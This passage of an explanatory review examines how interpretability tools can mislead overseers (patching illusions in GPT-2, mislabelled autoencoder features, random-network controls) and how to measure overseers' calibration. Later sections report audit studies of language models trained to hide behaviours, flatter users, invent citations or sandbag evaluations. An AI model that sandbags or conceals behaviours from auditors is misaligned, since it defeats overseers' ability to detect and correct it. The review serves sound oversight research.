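- The new output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output has become 5, although the patch never touched the third number. The first number set the size of the shift, because it differs between the two runs. The shift then moved the second number to 2, a value it never takes in normal use. Trying more inputs won't expose the mistake, because the patch works for every pair of numbers. Copying other parts of the activation will:

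| Copied from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Internal numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first and second numbers | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Sliders could mislead someone in the same way. Suppose a tool splits the activation for an input of 5 into three components: 2.5 × (1, 1, 0), 2.5 × (1, −1, 0) and 5 × (0, 0, 1). Switching off either the first or the third changes the output from 5 to 0, and switching off the second changes it to 10. But switching off the first and second together leaves the output at 5, because their effects cancel out. An engineer who tried only the first slider would seem to have excellent evidence that the first component produces the output, when the third does. This hypothetical example doesn't show how often real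 tools split activations in this way.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in the smallest GPT-2. They used sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8, which processes each token separately, seemed to contribute very little.

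Makelov and colleagues searched the block for a single direction that would make the model act as if the names had appeared in the other order. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names. It averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Cutting the gap by 100 per cent would make the two names equally likely. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output.

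| What they copied | Cut in the gap | Wrong name came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The rest of it | 0% | 0% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| A chosen direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying the chosen direction in the block cut the gap nearly in half, but copying the whole block, which includes that direction, widened it by 8 per cent. As in the tiny network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that does nothing by itself. Such parts are easy to find because the block computes 3,072 numbers and reduces them to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect its output.

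Repeating the experiment would not have revealed the problem, because the direction also worked on names, objects and sentence patterns that the search hadn't used. But when Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even larger. The effect is therefore poor evidence that training had taught this block to track the order of names.

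The same search can also find a direction that the model uses. The direction in the running total still cut the gap by 127.5 per cent after the researchers removed the part that the main name-copying heads can't read, and it was close to the direction those heads respond to most. The researchers recommend searching the running total and checking a direction's effect inside the model as well as on the output. PatchLens users copy whole activations from the running total, so they avoid this particular mistake.

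These findings may also explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, researchers can rewrite a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that in many middle layers of the largest GPT-2, a popular editing method does almost the same thing as a shift along one direction. That shift loses almost all its effect when the part that does nothing by itself is removed. The edit does change the model's answer, but that doesn't show where the model had stored the fact.

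### Illusion or discovery?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information across many numbers. They compare the tiny network to the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, which returns *x* but can be seen as copying it in two different ways. On this view, there is no single right answer about which copy the network "really" uses.

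Makelov and colleagues concede that if someone rotates the axes of the tiny network, the misleading direction plays the role of the third number. But they argue that attention heads and feed-forward blocks in a real model do different jobs, so an explanation that mixes them is less natural. They also accept that the block in layer 8 might contain two signals that cancel out, but they think this unlikely because their argument would imply a pair of cancelling signals in every such block between two parts that communicate.

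Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for an illusion, which removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checks whether the effect survives. They apply it to (0, 0, 1), the direction of the third number, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. The removal leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 with this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. The direction therefore loses 80 per cent of its effect and fails the test.

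That result depends on the length of what remains, which Makelov and colleagues rescaled to 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling makes the loss larger, but by the arithmetic it makes the loss smaller. Patching with (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives an activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its useless part leaves the same vector. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two in the tiny network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point, though not their numbers. It does distinguish them in GPT-2, where one direction fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent and the other only from 140.7 to 127.5.

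Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Copying the chosen direction in the block put the wrong name ahead only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Measuring how much a patch shrinks the right name's lead can mislead. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead over the wrong name halves but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues answer that a model often spreads a job over several components, so if patching each of three components removes half of the original lead, patching all three would change the answer.

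In a second experiment, on facts about things like landmarks, the patches did change many answers. But the researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues expect that it wouldn't work for others. The direction from the first experiment works on new sentences but rarely changes the answer. An expert who required a direction to change answers often and to work on new examples would not have been misled by either experiment.

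For an overseer, the word matters less than what they do next. Someone who read the 46.7 per cent as proof that the block handles the order of names might expect the model to fail without the block, but the result for the whole block suggests that it wouldn't. Neither paper measured how sure researchers were, so the dispute isn't evidence that anyone was too confident. It shows that specialists can disagree about what the same figures mean, which is a good reason not to be very confident.

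### Searching for a large effect

Makelov and colleagues found their directions with a search that rewards large changes in the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, asked how much of an effect found this way comes from the search. They compared such effects with the effect of copying the whole activation, which involves no search. They proved that if researchers divide an activation into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts, taken together, push the output in the opposite direction.

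Suppose a change of input alters a two-number activation by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit of either number. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. Copying only the part along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis raises it by 1.207, and copying the part at right angles to that lowers it by 0.207. A search for the largest effect will therefore settle on the 22.5-degree direction. Copying along that direction also raises the second number, which the change of input didn't affect, so the larger effect doesn't mean the direction is a purer version of the information.

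Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models. At the last activation before the output, the usual search found a direction with a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was between 1.6 and 3 times as large as the whole activation's, depending on the model. When they changed only the goal of the search, from making the desired answer as likely as possible to matching the effect of the whole activation, the median result was within 3 per cent of that effect.

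Earlier in the network, copying the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one set of film reviews, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9 per cent of the effect of swapping the entire review, while copying the learned direction had 86 per cent. At 4,300 places, copying the learned direction had an effect where copying the whole activation had no significant positive one, though most of those effects were small.

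However, an effect can be misleading without being too large. In the tiny network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not expose it. The comparison can also raise a false alarm. The running-total direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound cut the gap by more than the whole running total did.

An engineer who tries many sliders and keeps the one that changes the answer most is doing by hand what the search does automatically, and may get inflated effects for the same reason. This is an inference, because Tanyel and Ayvaz studied copying activations between runs, not steering, and had no human participants. They also found that directions made by subtracting one average activation from another, like those behind the chatbot trait scores, produced in total about 0.88 times the whole-activation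 effect. Inflated effects may therefore be less of a concern for people who use directions that nobody has tuned for effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz write that researchers usually count a larger change in the output as stronger evidence. If so, some published claims about where models store information are probably too strong. But this habit doesn't show how confident anyone felt, and researchers in the field noticed the problem themselves.

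### Labels that don't predict the effect

Many users pick a feature from a list instead of searching for a direction, and they rely on its label to predict what steering it will do. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested such labels on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using a sparse autoencoder for each of its 32 layers. Another language model had written each label from text that activated the feature, without testing how the feature affects the output.

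Some labels were accurate. Strengthening a feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" made the model finish a sentence about summer with something sorrowful. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the favourite drink in the model's output from a margarita to coffee.

A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". An engineer who suppressed the feature only in sentences about drinks could see the expected effect every time and never discover that the label was wrong. People make the same mistake in Wason's number puzzle, where they often test only examples that fit their guess.

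Features in layers 6 and 19 had the same label as the one in layer 29, but all three behaved differently. Layer 18 had five features with coffee-related labels. The researchers wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label, but the feature with the matching label responded most strongly to only two of the five lists. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of tokens.

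The strength of steering also mattered. Setting a tennis feature to a strength of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and hot tea at 6, and began to damage the grammar at 8. Strengthening a feature about "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. Some of these odd results may be due to chance, because the examples show one continuation for each setting, all from a single random seed, and almost any small disturbance might change the answer from baseball to soccer.

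The study concludes that a description alone doesn't reliably predict whether a feature will behave as expected. Its examples support that, but the researchers selected them, so they can't show what share of labels fail. An overseer would want to know that share, because labels that predict the effect 95 per cent of the time justify much more confidence than labels that do so half the time. The study also warns that impressive demonstrations may lead users to overestimate how well anyone can understand and control a model. That is plausible, but the study involved no users, so it couldn't test this.

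Anthropic's earlier research points to part of the cause. According to the coffee study, that research found that a feature's activation strength predicts the effect of removing it much less accurately than an estimate based on the output does. SemanticLens ranks components by their estimated effect but labels them by what activates them, so an engineer has more reason to trust its ranking than its labels.

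### Testing the method on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. They found brain activity that appeared related to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some seemed significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models needs a similar check. If a method finds an explanation in a network that can't contain one, finding an explanation in a trained network means little. The paper proposes repeating each analysis on null models. To make one, researchers destroy the mechanism they are looking for and keep as much of the rest of the network as possible. They could randomise all the weights or only one block, or use a partly trained version. Each option tests something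 different. For example, randomising one block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

Suppose researchers make *B* null models and the method does at least as well on *k* of them as on the real one. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If none of twenty null models matches the real one, *p* is 1/21, or just under .05, so the check can take fairly little compute.

The paper applies the test to probes, which look for information in a layer, and compares each trained model with 100 randomised versions. In the first experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised networks at any layer.

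In the second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks. In the third, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the model's learned representations of individual tokens and randomised only the layers that process them. The token representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference between random and trained was clearly significant by the last layers.

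Much of the information about sentiment and grammar is already in the words, and enough of it survives a pass through random layers for a probe to use. These results don't show that BERT lacks this information, but it would be a mistake to credit the model with working it out. The experiments also read activations without changing them, so they are more directly relevant to the logit lens or a wheel of trait scores than to a slider.

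Other researchers have reported similar results for a wider range of methods. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly interpretable features from language models with random weights. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that methods for matching a network to a simple algorithm can succeed on random networks too. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that the CausalGym benchmark's creators saw the usual search find effects in an untrained model.

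A feature found in a network with random weights may still describe something real. If a component in such a network responds to "coffee", it has picked up a pattern in the text, because the same word always enters the network as the same numbers, but it didn't learn that pattern in training. A tidy list of labelled components is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found what a trained model learned, since a list from a random network would look just as convincing.

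A trained network may allow several explanations that pass the same test, so comparing it with random networks won't solve every problem. In an example from *The Dead Salmons*, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. One person switches off B and finds that A alone gives the right answer every time. Another switches off A and finds the same for B. Both experiments succeed, the explanations are equally simple, and both people could have good reasons to be confident. To discover that both components matter, they would have to set each one to 1 when the input is 0 and see the output change. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal this.

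The paper's proposals don't include studies of what people understand, so it doesn't address how confident an engineer using a slider should be. But its test could help. For the engineer, other components of similar strength in the same classifier would be a better comparison than a fully random classifier, which has no right answers to restore (studies of people can use decoy controls for a related purpose). A tool could switch off twenty such components in the background and show the results beside the slider, since few people would do this by hand.

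## Measuring whether confidence matches understanding of a model's boundaries

An engineer can compare a component with twenty others and still not know which new photographs the classifier will get wrong. To test whether the engineer's confidence is justified, researchers have to ask the engineer to predict what the model will do in new cases, record how sure the engineer is of each prediction, and then run the model. The studies of steering, patching and trait scores each left out at least one of these steps.

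### Choosing the cases

Suppose the engineer has spent an hour with the image classifier and its sliders. The researchers close the tool, show sixty new photographs one at a time, and ask whether the classifier will name each one correctly. The engineer answers yes or no and gives the probability that this answer is right, from 50 to 100 per cent. The scale starts at 50 because anyone who thinks "yes" has only a 30 per cent chance of being right should answer "no" and give 70 per cent.

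The engineer has to keep the tool closed during the test, or they could try each photograph. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with AI models as the predictors. They barred steering and patching because a predictor that can change the internals comes close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. In real work, an overseer can keep the tool open but can't try every input the model will receive after release.

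A third of the photographs should resemble those the engineer explored, such as household objects with handwritten notes on them. Another third should be different, such as logos, patterned fabric and pictures with no writing at all. The rest should be pairs from either side of a known boundary. Researchers can find a boundary by adding a misleading word to a photograph and enlarging the word until the classifier's answer changes. The photographs from just before and just after the change look almost the same, so someone who knows only that "writing confuses the classifier" will get one of the two wrong.

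The researchers should classify photographs as near or far before anyone makes a prediction, and without using the tool's labels. If "text" is a poor label for a component, sorting photographs by that component would carry the labeling error into the test.

They should also grade every prediction against what the model does, never against the tool's readings. Otherwise people can score well by repeating those readings, as they could in the trial of trait scores. With a language model, this means running each prompt many times. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30.

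Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. They excluded everything in between, which makes the grading clear but removes some cases close to the boundary. Researchers could instead grade each prediction against one fresh response. A well-informed person would then give about an 87 per cent chance of a mistake on the original Gemma prompt, and graders should not penalise that as hesitation.

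### Prediction tests with people

Researchers have long asked people to predict what a model will do, but usually not how sure they are of their predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates on models that classified film reviews or predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. In one version, students saw 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other version, students saw an input and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer a changed version of the input.

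Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, students could have done well while ignoring the model. The film-review model was right about 81 per cent of the time, so anyone who could tell praise from criticism could have predicted about 81 per cent of its answers.

Explanations clearly helped in only two of twenty overlapping comparisons. A method that scores each input's contribution improved predictions on the income data by 11 percentage points, and one that shows the most similar known example improved predictions about altered inputs by about 10 points. Since chance would produce about one such result in twenty, these two results are weak evidence that either method worked.

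Testing language models in place of students would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found signs that these stand-ins mostly solve the task themselves. On several datasets, the stand-ins matched more than 70 per cent of a model's answers knowing only the task and the possible answers, and explanations changed their predictions little. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so the stand-ins must have shared many of its mistakes. People may also share a model's mistakes, so their ability to predict it should be tested before they use the tool. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong.

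Including extra model errors in a test makes confidence harder to measure. An engineer who knows that a classifier is usually right 80 per cent of the time will look overconfident on a test where it is right half the time, even if their confidence is appropriate for the classifier's normal use. Researchers can avoid this by telling people in advance what proportion of the test cases the classifier gets wrong, or by weighting the results to match the usual proportion. Hase and Bansal checked that their students understood the mix of correct and incorrect predictions.

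The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends much the same kind of test, and measures an explanation's usefulness as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

It also suggests asking people to find the cause of an error, propose a fix, and interpret the same explanation independently to see whether they agree. None of its measures covers confidence. If an explanation raised people's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent and their confidence from 60 to 95, the formula would show a ten-point gain but not the overconfidence. The measure based on fixing errors can also miss a lack of understanding, since P7 corrected the classifier's answer without finding out why it was wrong.

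### Three overseers with the same accuracy

The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number:

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability that a prediction is right, and *o* is 1 if it turns out right and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

The score splits into three parts:

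Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

To calculate them, researchers group a person's predictions by stated probability. If *r* is the share of all *N* predictions that were right, and *r*ₖ is the share in a group of *n*ₖ predictions made with probability *p*ₖ, then

calibration error = sum of (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)²

resolution = sum of (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*r*ₖ − *r*)²

outcome variance = *r*(1 − *r*)

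Poorer calibration raises the score, and better resolution lowers it.

Suppose three overseers each make 20 predictions and get 14 right. Overseer A reports 70 per cent confidence every time, and B reports 95 per cent. C reports 90 per cent on ten familiar cases and gets nine right, then reports 50 per cent on ten unfamiliar cases and gets five right.

| Overseer | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
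|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

For B, the 14 right predictions add 14 × 0.05² = 0.035 and the six wrong ones add 6 × 0.95² = 5.415. The total is 5.45, and dividing by 20 gives 0.2725, which is worse than the 0.25 B would have scored by saying 50 per cent every time.

All three are equally accurate, but only C knows where their knowledge stops. This matters when they have to act. Suppose they earn 4 cents for acting on a right prediction and lose 16 for acting on a wrong one, the stakes in the adviser game by Bansal and colleagues. They can also send any case to a colleague at no cost, so acting is worthwhile only when they are more than 80 per cent sure. A sends everything to the colleague and earns nothing. B acts on all twenty and loses 40 cents. C acts on the ten familiar cases and earns 20 cents.

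An overall average can also obscure where someone is overconfident. B is overconfident by 25 percentage points overall, but if B got the same cases right as C, B was overconfident by 5 points on familiar cases and 45 on unfamiliar ones. Researchers studying tinkering should report the two kinds of cases separately, because an hour with a slider might improve someone's calibration on familiar photographs and worsen it on unfamiliar ones.

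Twenty predictions are too few to judge one person. If C's 14 right answers had been spread at random across the twenty cases, the two groups would have differed by four or more right answers about 14 per cent of the time. With sixty predictions in the same proportions, the gap would be twelve, and chance would produce one at least that large well under 1 per cent of the time.

Offering only a few probabilities, such as 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent, also helps. If someone gives a different probability for each of twenty predictions, every group contains a single prediction, and the formula gives the highest possible resolution whatever the person knows.

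When people differ in accuracy, their outcome variance also differs, which makes the components of their Brier scores awkward to compare. Researchers can solve this by converting each answer into a probability that the model will fail, so that "it will get this right, 90 per cent" becomes a 10 per cent chance of failure. The Brier score stays the same, but outcome variance now depends only on the photographs. If two people saw the same photographs, any difference between their scores comes from calibration and resolution.

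### Paying for honest probabilities

People may shade their answers to look competent or cautious, so it matters what researchers pay them for. Suppose each prediction starts out worth a dollar, and the person loses (*p* − *o*)² dollars. If they really believe that the chance of being right is *q*, they expect to lose

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

They can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. So an engineer who is 70 per cent sure expects to lose 21 cents by reporting 70 per cent, 25 cents by reporting 50 per cent, and 30 cents by reporting 100 per cent.

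Some other payment schemes seem fair but reward exaggeration. If people lose the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, the same engineer expects to lose 42 cents by honestly saying 70 per cent but only 30 cents by saying 100. Paying only for right answers gives people no reason to care what probability they state. A single prize for the best score can also encourage exaggeration, because someone who states extreme probabilities may be more likely to come first than someone who answers honestly.

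Few participants will want to work through the algebra, so researchers can tell them that honest answers earn the most on average and let them practise on a few cases with the payments shown.

### What other measures miss

Asking people to rate an explanation is much easier than testing them on sixty photographs, but the ratings may be a poor guide to what they can predict. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the model had given its answer. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in students' accuracy of between a 2.9 percentage point fall and a 5.2 point rise. A combination of four kinds of explanation received some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve students' predictions.

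Judges could instead grade people's written explanations of how a model works. But nobody fully understands a large network, so judges would have no complete answer to grade against, and a person can write a good explanation by paraphrasing labels on the screen. Explanations can also miss practical knowledge. A cyclist who draws the chain in the wrong place but knows that wet leaves are slippery would do badly at explaining a bicycle, but well on a test of predicting when it will skid.

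A rise in trust may be justified, so trust ratings should be paired with an accuracy test. Reliance, meaning how often people follow a model's advice, is closer to what overseers do. Researchers often measure it with games in which good decisions earn money. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites studies in which people relied more on a model when it seemed more human or gave explanations. Relying on a model for those reasons doesn't show that people know where it fails.

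Correlations between confidence and accuracy come closest to measuring resolution, but they are unaffected by how high the confidence is overall. An overseer D could get the same cases right as C but report 99 per cent confidence on the familiar ones and 95 on the unfamiliar ones. The correlation would be about 0.44 for both, but D's Brier score would be 0.275, slightly worse than B's, because D is almost certain on the unfamiliar cases and right only about half the time.

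Kaur and colleagues found that people who were more confident they understood the charts tended to read them better. This correlation across people helps an employer choose between two people, but it doesn't show whether either was more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

Karvonen and colleagues asked their AI predictors for probabilities but scored them on accuracy and on a ranking measure, the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one. C and D would also do equally well on the ranking measure. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which tests language models' stated confidence, measures calibration separately from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Studies of overseers should also measure the two separately.

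### When nearly everyone is right

A test also fails if it is too easy. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied how well people follow a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that some language models write before answering. Eighteen people each examined three traces: one as plain text, one as expandable blocks and one as a timeline. They judged whether the model's final answer was correct and rated their confidence in that judgment from 1 to 5.

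Seventeen of the 18 were right with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline, and median confidence was 5, 5 and 4 respectively. These similar figures don't establish that the format made no difference, because most people could solve one of the problems without reading the trace. It asked how many clips someone had sold in total after selling 48 in April and half as many in May.

With 50 of 54 judgments right, outcome variance is only about 0.07, compared with 0.21 for the three overseers. Resolution can't exceed outcome variance, so even someone who knew exactly which judgments were wrong could hardly have scored much higher than the others. Each person also made only three judgments, too few to compare their confidence when right and when wrong.

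Harder questions did reveal differences. When participants had to find the step at which the model became confident in its answer, 13 were right with the blocks, 11 with plain text and 8 with the timeline. When they estimated what share of the reasoning was checking, the median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with either the blocks or the timeline. But both displays showed that share directly, so the second result is better evidence that participants could read a chart than that they understood the model.

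The displays also included summaries written by another AI model, which may be why people who used the displays wrote better summaries of the model's strategy. The question about the model's own confidence was the best one for comparing people's confidence with their accuracy, because no display gave the answer and people got it wrong fairly often. But Felder and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence only on whether the final answer was correct, a question almost nobody got wrong.

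### Planting a fault

Researchers can search for an existing boundary by trial and error, or they can create one. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict how patients would fare. They then made 24 flawed copies by adding a fault δ to a model's output *f*:

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + δ(*x*)

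The output is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. One kind of fault subtracted 1 from the output for patients in a particular group, which turns a predicted risk of 50 per cent into 27 per cent. Another added or subtracted 1 for every patient whose age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke was above a certain level.

Faults like these suit a test of boundaries because the researchers know exactly where each one starts. If a model adds 1 for patients over 72, they can ask an overseer to predict its output for otherwise identical patients aged 71 and 73. An overseer who has found only that the model treats older patients oddly will struggle with that pair, unlike one who has found the cut-off.

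The auditor in this study was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which could query the models but not see inside them. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, but 60 per cent of the 1,089 problem reports that Liu and Yang could check were wrong. Most of the wrong reports described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described things that weren't in the model at all. An exercise that counted only the faults found would have missed these errors. The eight clean models also help, because an auditor who knows that every model has a fault is always right to suspect one.

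Planting a fault in a language model is less exact. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and to avoid admitting it. The models didn't show their behaviours on every relevant prompt. They might also have inherited other problems from the original model, so an auditor could report a real problem and still be marked wrong. Predictions about individual cases avoid this difficulty because each can be checked against the model's response, regardless of what was planted.

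Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations, all of which had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. None of the tools helped AI predictors foresee how changing a prompt would affect behaviours the team had found in ordinary models. The team suggests that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusual traces in its activations, which a tool can detect, and that natural behaviours leave no such traces.

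If so, an overseer who practises on planted faults could become well calibrated about them but overconfident about everything else. A good test would use planted faults to place some cases precisely, and natural failures to check whether the results carry over.

### Auditors and their confidence

Sam Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who didn't know what the objective was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. Their summary doesn't include how confident the teams were, so readers can't tell from it whether the team that failed knew it had failed.

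Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. Each agent ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. An agent that was sure of a correct first guess therefore scored the same as one that happened to be right on its tenth. The researchers could easily have asked for a probability with each guess.

In one comparison, agents that could only chat with a model found its hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time, while agents that could also steer the model towards honesty found it only 22.3 per cent of the time. Steering often produced confessions to misbehaviour the models didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Another kind of steering, based on prompts that draw out confessions, did help with some models. Because the agents' probabilities for their answers were not recorded, it is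 unclear whether the misled agents were confident in their wrong answers or just had no better ones.

Liu and Yang asked their AI auditor how likely it was that unexpected patterns in the models would also hold in later patients, and planned to test whether these probabilities separated true claims from false ones. But the auditor gave no probabilities for its reports of problems in the models, so nobody can tell whether it was less sure of the 60 per cent that failed the check.

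The best record of human auditors' confidence comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A small team of auditors received five language models, two of which had been trained to hide some of their abilities, and stated a probability that each model was doing so. At first the auditors relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. They gave four models a probability between 91 and 95 per cent, but only one of those four was hiding abilities. They gave the other model that was hiding abilities 25 per cent and called it the only one fit to deploy.

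Those five probabilities have a Brier score of 0.63, far worse than the 0.25 the auditors would have got by saying 50 per cent each time. The score improved to 0.45 after they could train the models as well as question them. They had hardly used the models' internals, so tinkering hadn't made them overconfident. One of their tools read activations and correctly pointed to the guilty model they had missed, but they didn't trust it enough to act on it.

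To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of guilt of at least 90 per cent to every guilty model and no more than 50 per cent to every innocent one. Taylor and colleagues think this rule probably led the auditors to exaggerate their confidence. An auditor who was 80 per cent sure of a model's guilt had good reason to say 90. Paying auditors based on the Brier score would have discouraged this. The auditors' scores also come from one team and five models, so they are a poor guide to how auditors do in general.

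The auditors also gave a separate probability for each task, which shows how they extended their findings to cases they hadn't tested. One guilty model underperformed on a single type of task, and they initially put the probability of this at 75 per cent. They later trained models on examples of other tasks to bring out hidden abilities, but ran out of time before doing the same for this task. They still lowered their probability for it to 45 per cent, presumably because training on the other tasks had revealed so little.

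## Comparison groups that isolate the effect of tinkering

A test on new photographs can show that an engineer is overconfident, but not that tinkering caused the overconfidence. The engineer may have been just as confident before opening the tool, or spending an hour with the classifier in some other way might have had the same effect. To find out, researchers have to compare people who tinker with people who do nearly the same things without tinkering. None of the studies of steering, patching or trait scores included that comparison.

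### One classifier, five groups

Suppose researchers recruit people with some training in machine learning and randomly assign each person to one of five groups. Everyone gets the same short lesson and 45 minutes with the same image classifier. Participants then close the tool and predict the classifier's answers on sixty new photographs, giving a probability for each prediction.

| Group | What people do for 45 minutes |
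|---|---|
| No internal tool | Look at photographs and the classifier's answers |
| Static display | Also see each photograph's top components, with labels and example images |
| Replay | Watch a recording of one live participant's session |
| Live tinkering | Choose photographs and components, move sliders and rerun the classifier |
| Live tinkering with decoys | The same, but each slider moves a different component from the one on its label |

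Comparing the static display with no tool shows what people gain from seeing the components, and comparing replay with the static display shows what they gain from seeing someone change them. The replay and live groups see identical changes and results, so any difference between them comes from making the changes oneself, which includes choosing the tests and deciding when to stop. People with decoys also use sliders that change the answers, but the labels are wrong. If they end up as confident as people with real sliders, the confidence can't depend much on the labels being right.

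The groups should also see the same number of results. If a live participant runs the classifier forty times, the person watching the recording sees those forty runs, and people in the first two groups see forty answers. But forty live runs may cover only ten photographs, because people rerun the same photograph with different settings. Someone without the tool could see forty different photographs in that time and might learn more about where the classifier fails. The comparison is still fair, because an overseer with a free hour also has to choose between testing a few photographs repeatedly and looking at many.

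Researchers can make the decoys by swapping labels and example images between components with similar estimated effects on the answer. The slider marked "text" might then turn down a component that responds to stripes. The decoys should correct wrong answers about as often as the real sliders do, since people probably gain confidence from seeing successes. Decoys test whether a person finds explanations where there are none, as a random network does for a method.

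### How to read the results

The figures below are invented. Confidence is the average probability people gave for their predictions, and accuracy is the percentage they got right.

| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal tool | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Static display | 66 | 65 | 1 |
| Replay | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Live tinkering | 84 | 71 | 13 |
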